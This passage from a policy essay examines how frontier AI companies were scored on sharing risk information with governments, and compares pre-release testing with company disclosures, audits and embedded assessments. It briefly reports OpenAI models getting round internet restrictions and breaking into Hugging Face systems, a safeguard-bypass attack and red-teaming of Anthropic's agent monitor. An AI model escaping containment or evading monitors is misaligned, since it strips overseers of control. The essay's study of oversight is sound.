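If giving the US institute access to an unreleased model earns OpenAI and Anthropic a point, Google has a good claim to one too. TIME's sources said that the UK institute had tested Gemini Ultra, the largest version of the model on which the study scored Google, and the study's indicator refers to "government" without specifying the US government. Wang and colleagues could not have used TIME's report under their own rules, because it came from the press and appeared after their cut-off.

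| | As published | If access does not count | If access counts, including Google's to the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 (83.3%) | 24 (80.0%) | 25 (83.3%) |
| Anthropic | 24 (80.0%) | 23 (76.7%) | 24 (80.0%) |
| Google | 23 (76.7%) | 23 (76.7%) | 24 (80.0%) |
| Companies that shared with government | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Average for the information-sharing pledge | 53.1% | 50.0% | 54.7% |

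Google ties with Anthropic whichever rule is applied to all three companies. Anthropic's published lead therefore depends on the US government having announced its agreement with Anthropic, while Google's arrangement with Britain was mostly private.

Google's claim is weaker on one condition, that the mechanism be sustained, because only one test was reported. Hersey wrote in September 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind "continue to share their models" with testing bodies in both countries. But that was nine months after the study's cut-off, and it does not show how regular Google's arrangement with Britain was in 2024.

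If the study were repeated with evidence from 2026, Google would probably get the point anyway, and so would Microsoft, because both signed agreements with the American center that May. That would bring the total to four of the 16 companies. xAI also signed an agreement, but it never joined the White House commitments.

None of these changes is large, and the scores are too imprecise for a single point to matter much. For example, Scale AI has a point for sharing with other companies in the score table, but not in the written explanation of its scores. Removing that point would lower all three averages for the information-sharing pledge by about 1.6 percentage points.

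A larger problem is that a company can satisfy all four indicators by having a channel for information, without any evidence of what passed through it. Six of the seven points for belonging to a forum that shares risks came from membership of the Frontier Model Forum. Larkfield, the invented company that told nobody its unreleased model could break into a water utility, had already joined an industry forum. If that forum circulated sensitive information among its members and Larkfield had also signed an access agreement, Larkfield could have scored four out of four for information sharing while keeping its most important discovery secret.

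### Joining a forum and telling a government

The only definite act in the White House pledge was setting up or joining a forum, which all 16 companies did. The promise about governments was much vaguer, and at most three companies could show that they had acted on it by the end of 2024. This is what one would expect if companies keep precise promises better than vague ones. Failing to join a forum would have visibly broken the pledge, but a company that had told officials nothing could say it was still working toward doing so. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

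However, joining a forum is also much easier than sharing information. All 16 companies got the point for belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST had set up. A company can join without revealing anything embarrassing, while telling officials about a dangerous ability could delay a product or invite regulation. The researchers found no evidence that companies used the consortium to give the government private information. The drafters may also have been specific about the forum because the companies had already agreed to create one, which made that promise easy to keep.

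The other commitments give a rough way to separate a promise's precision from the burden of keeping it. The companies promised to offer bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, or to include AI systems in their existing bounty programmes. This promise is fairly precise, and secrecy cannot explain a missing programme, because a bounty works only if researchers know about it. Yet eight of the 16 companies scored zero, while 12 got the point for the much vaguer promise to advance AI safety research.

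So cost and self-interest probably explain more of the pattern than wording does. Companies publish safety research partly because it attracts staff and improves their products. Precise wording is still useful because it lets outsiders establish that half the companies had no bounty programme for AI. Outsiders can't be as confident that 14 companies told governments nothing, since a company may have warned officials privately without publishing any record of it.

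### Other scorecards

An earlier review reached a similar conclusion by a simpler method. In July 2024, a year after the commitments were made, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, writing for MIT Technology Review, asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each promise. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the review found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less evidence of progress on sharing information. It appeared a month before OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute, so it does not cover those agreements.

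The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the most recent broad scorecard. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. For information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B−, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI got a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral got a D−.

Those grades are very weak evidence of what governments learned. Only one of the ten indicators behind them covers reporting serious incidents to governments and other companies, and companies can earn credit on it for commitments and published plans as well as for actual reports. The others include whether a company publishes its chatbot's standing instructions, has signed the European Union's code of practice, and answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.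 A company could earn a good grade for its public disclosures without telling officials anything in private.

The index counts outside testing before release as part of risk assessment, on which the three leading companies each got C+. It grades information sharing separately, so an access agreement would help a company's grade for assessing risk but would not directly improve its grade for sharing information.

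The Future of Life Institute's index also recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses one of the company's own risk thresholds. This would be a stronger promise, and it would clearly count as sharing information, because OpenAI would be passing on a conclusion it had already reached.

SaferAI, a research nonprofit, has scored the safety frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied 65 criteria to 12 of them. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria were demanding because they drew on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods.

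These scores concern the wording of the frameworks, so they cannot show whether a company told a government anything. They do help explain why that is hard to judge. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. The Seoul pledge to inform home governments has the same weakness.

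### What access produces and what sharing would add

Access lets a government produce information for itself, while sharing gives it information that a company already has. A road safety agency can crash a new car into a wall and learn how well the car protects its passengers, perhaps better than the manufacturer knows, but the test will not reveal that the manufacturer has received 300 complaints about the brakes.

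The White House pledge covers three subjects, and access helps unevenly with them.

| Subject of the pledge | What testing before release can reveal | What the company may know that testing misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety risks | Little, since the institutes concentrate on weapons, hacking and similar dangers | Fraud, harassment and other abuse by real users |
| Dangerous or emergent capabilities | Abilities in the fields that testers examine | Results of internal tests, surprises during training, and the abilities of models it uses only internally |
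| Attempts to circumvent safeguards | Whether the testers' own attacks work | Who has attacked the safeguards, by what methods, and how often they succeeded |

Access comes closest to sharing risk information in the case of dangerous capabilities. An institute that finds a model can carry out a cyberattack has learned something the pledge was meant to reveal, and may have learned it before the public could use the model. But testers find only what they look for, and emergent abilities are often unexpected. The company's researchers work with the model for months and may come across such an ability by accident, and they also have the results of their own tests.

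Access is much less useful for the other two subjects. Testers who attack a model's safeguards learn that a determined person could get past them, but not that a criminal group did so last week to an older version of the same product. Testing before release also cannot reveal how the public misuses the new model. The company can find this out from its records once people start using the model, and the pledge still applies after release.

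Outside testing can also miss incidents inside a company. In 2026, OpenAI models got round restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the working systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the clearest example of what ordinary outside testing misses. Questioning a model from outside can show whether it can break into a network, but not whether the company's own barriers would contain it.

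Models that a company uses only internally may never reach a government tester. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company in its index to disclose how outside testing of its models related to internal use. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long the other companies use a model internally before testing ends.

The point awarded to OpenAI and Anthropic can reasonably be defended. An unreleased model's abilities are private information, and a company that lets officials test the model gives up control over what they find. The arrangement continues from one model to the next, and its main purpose is safety. For dangerous capabilities, this amounts to sharing information, and it would be unreasonable to give a company more credit for writing a memo about its model than for letting officials examine it.

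It would be a mistake to treat that as sharing on all three subjects. A yes-or-no indicator cannot show that a company did well on one subject but left no evidence on the others. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their scoring could lose valuable detail of this kind, and released their explanations and sources so that others could score the companies differently.

Companies sometimes shared information along with access. In 2025, OpenAI gave British testers its internal policy on biological misuse and prototypes of its safeguards. This counts as sharing because the testers could not have learned the same things by questioning the finished model, though OpenAI provided the material by choice.

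Access does even less to fulfil the Seoul promise to share unpublished details of how a company assesses and manages risk. A tester cannot learn from questioning a model how the company chose its danger thresholds, what it concluded from its own assessments, or who decided that a risk was acceptable. The company has to provide that information, and an access agreement helps with this only if it also gives officials a secure way to receive it.

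### Is a test worth more than a report?

Defenders of access can reply that governments should prefer it to a company's report on its own model, which may be incomplete, too optimistic or written to satisfy lawyers. Officials who run their own tests do not have to rely on the company's account. British ministers gave this as a reason for creating the UK institute.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", because the practice has a poor record in other industries. They also warn that when companies decide what to disclose, outsiders cannot tell whether a bad result was softened or withheld. If a company reports "some residual weakness" in its safeguards, that might mean almost anything. The institutes' 2024 finding that one attack worked on 98% of harmful requests within five attempts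 is much more specific.

This reply is a good defence of testing, since a competent government test is usually better evidence than the company's own account when both have examined the same question. But no government test covers much of what is in the pledge. Officials cannot reproduce an incident that nobody has told them about, or measure how often real users defeat a company's safeguards without seeing its records, so even an imperfect company report on those matters is more useful than an excellent test of something else.

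Brundage and colleagues do not think that testing models is enough either. They argue that danger arises from the way a company's software, hardware and management work together, and that a model can do harm without being released. They therefore want auditors to examine a company's records, interview its staff and check its security, as well as test its models. They propose four levels of audit, each giving more confidence than the last. The first is about the best that existed in January 2026. The second, which requires more access to private information and less reliance on what the company says, is the near-term goal they recommend for the most advanced companies.

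Reports and tests are also more useful together. If a company had given the institute its own results from hacking tests, and the institute's results were much worse, either one side would have made a mistake or the company would have judged itself too generously, and both would be worth knowing. An institute with only its own results cannot make this comparison, and it may spend a week repeating work the company did a month earlier.

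Outside assessors have begun to get access that blurs the distinction between giving access and sharing information. In an embedded assessment, an independent evaluator works inside a company with much the same access as an employee, including to staff, internal systems and records. METR carried out the first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident.

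When a company lets an evaluator read incident reports and agents' activity logs, it is sharing what it already knows, so this kind of access includes sharing. The access was still limited at OpenAI, where the evaluators could not question the model involved and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Since then, according to Charnock and colleagues, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded assessments.

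But the evaluators in both cases came from private organisations, and the White House pledge was about informing governments. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months, with serious concerns going first to a senior employee and then to the company's board or a similar body. As the practice matures, they would have evaluators take the worst unresolved problems to a government if those routes fail. Under this arrangement, an evaluator at Larkfield might read about the danger to the water utility within days of its discovery, while the government might not hear of it until the company's board had failed to deal with it.
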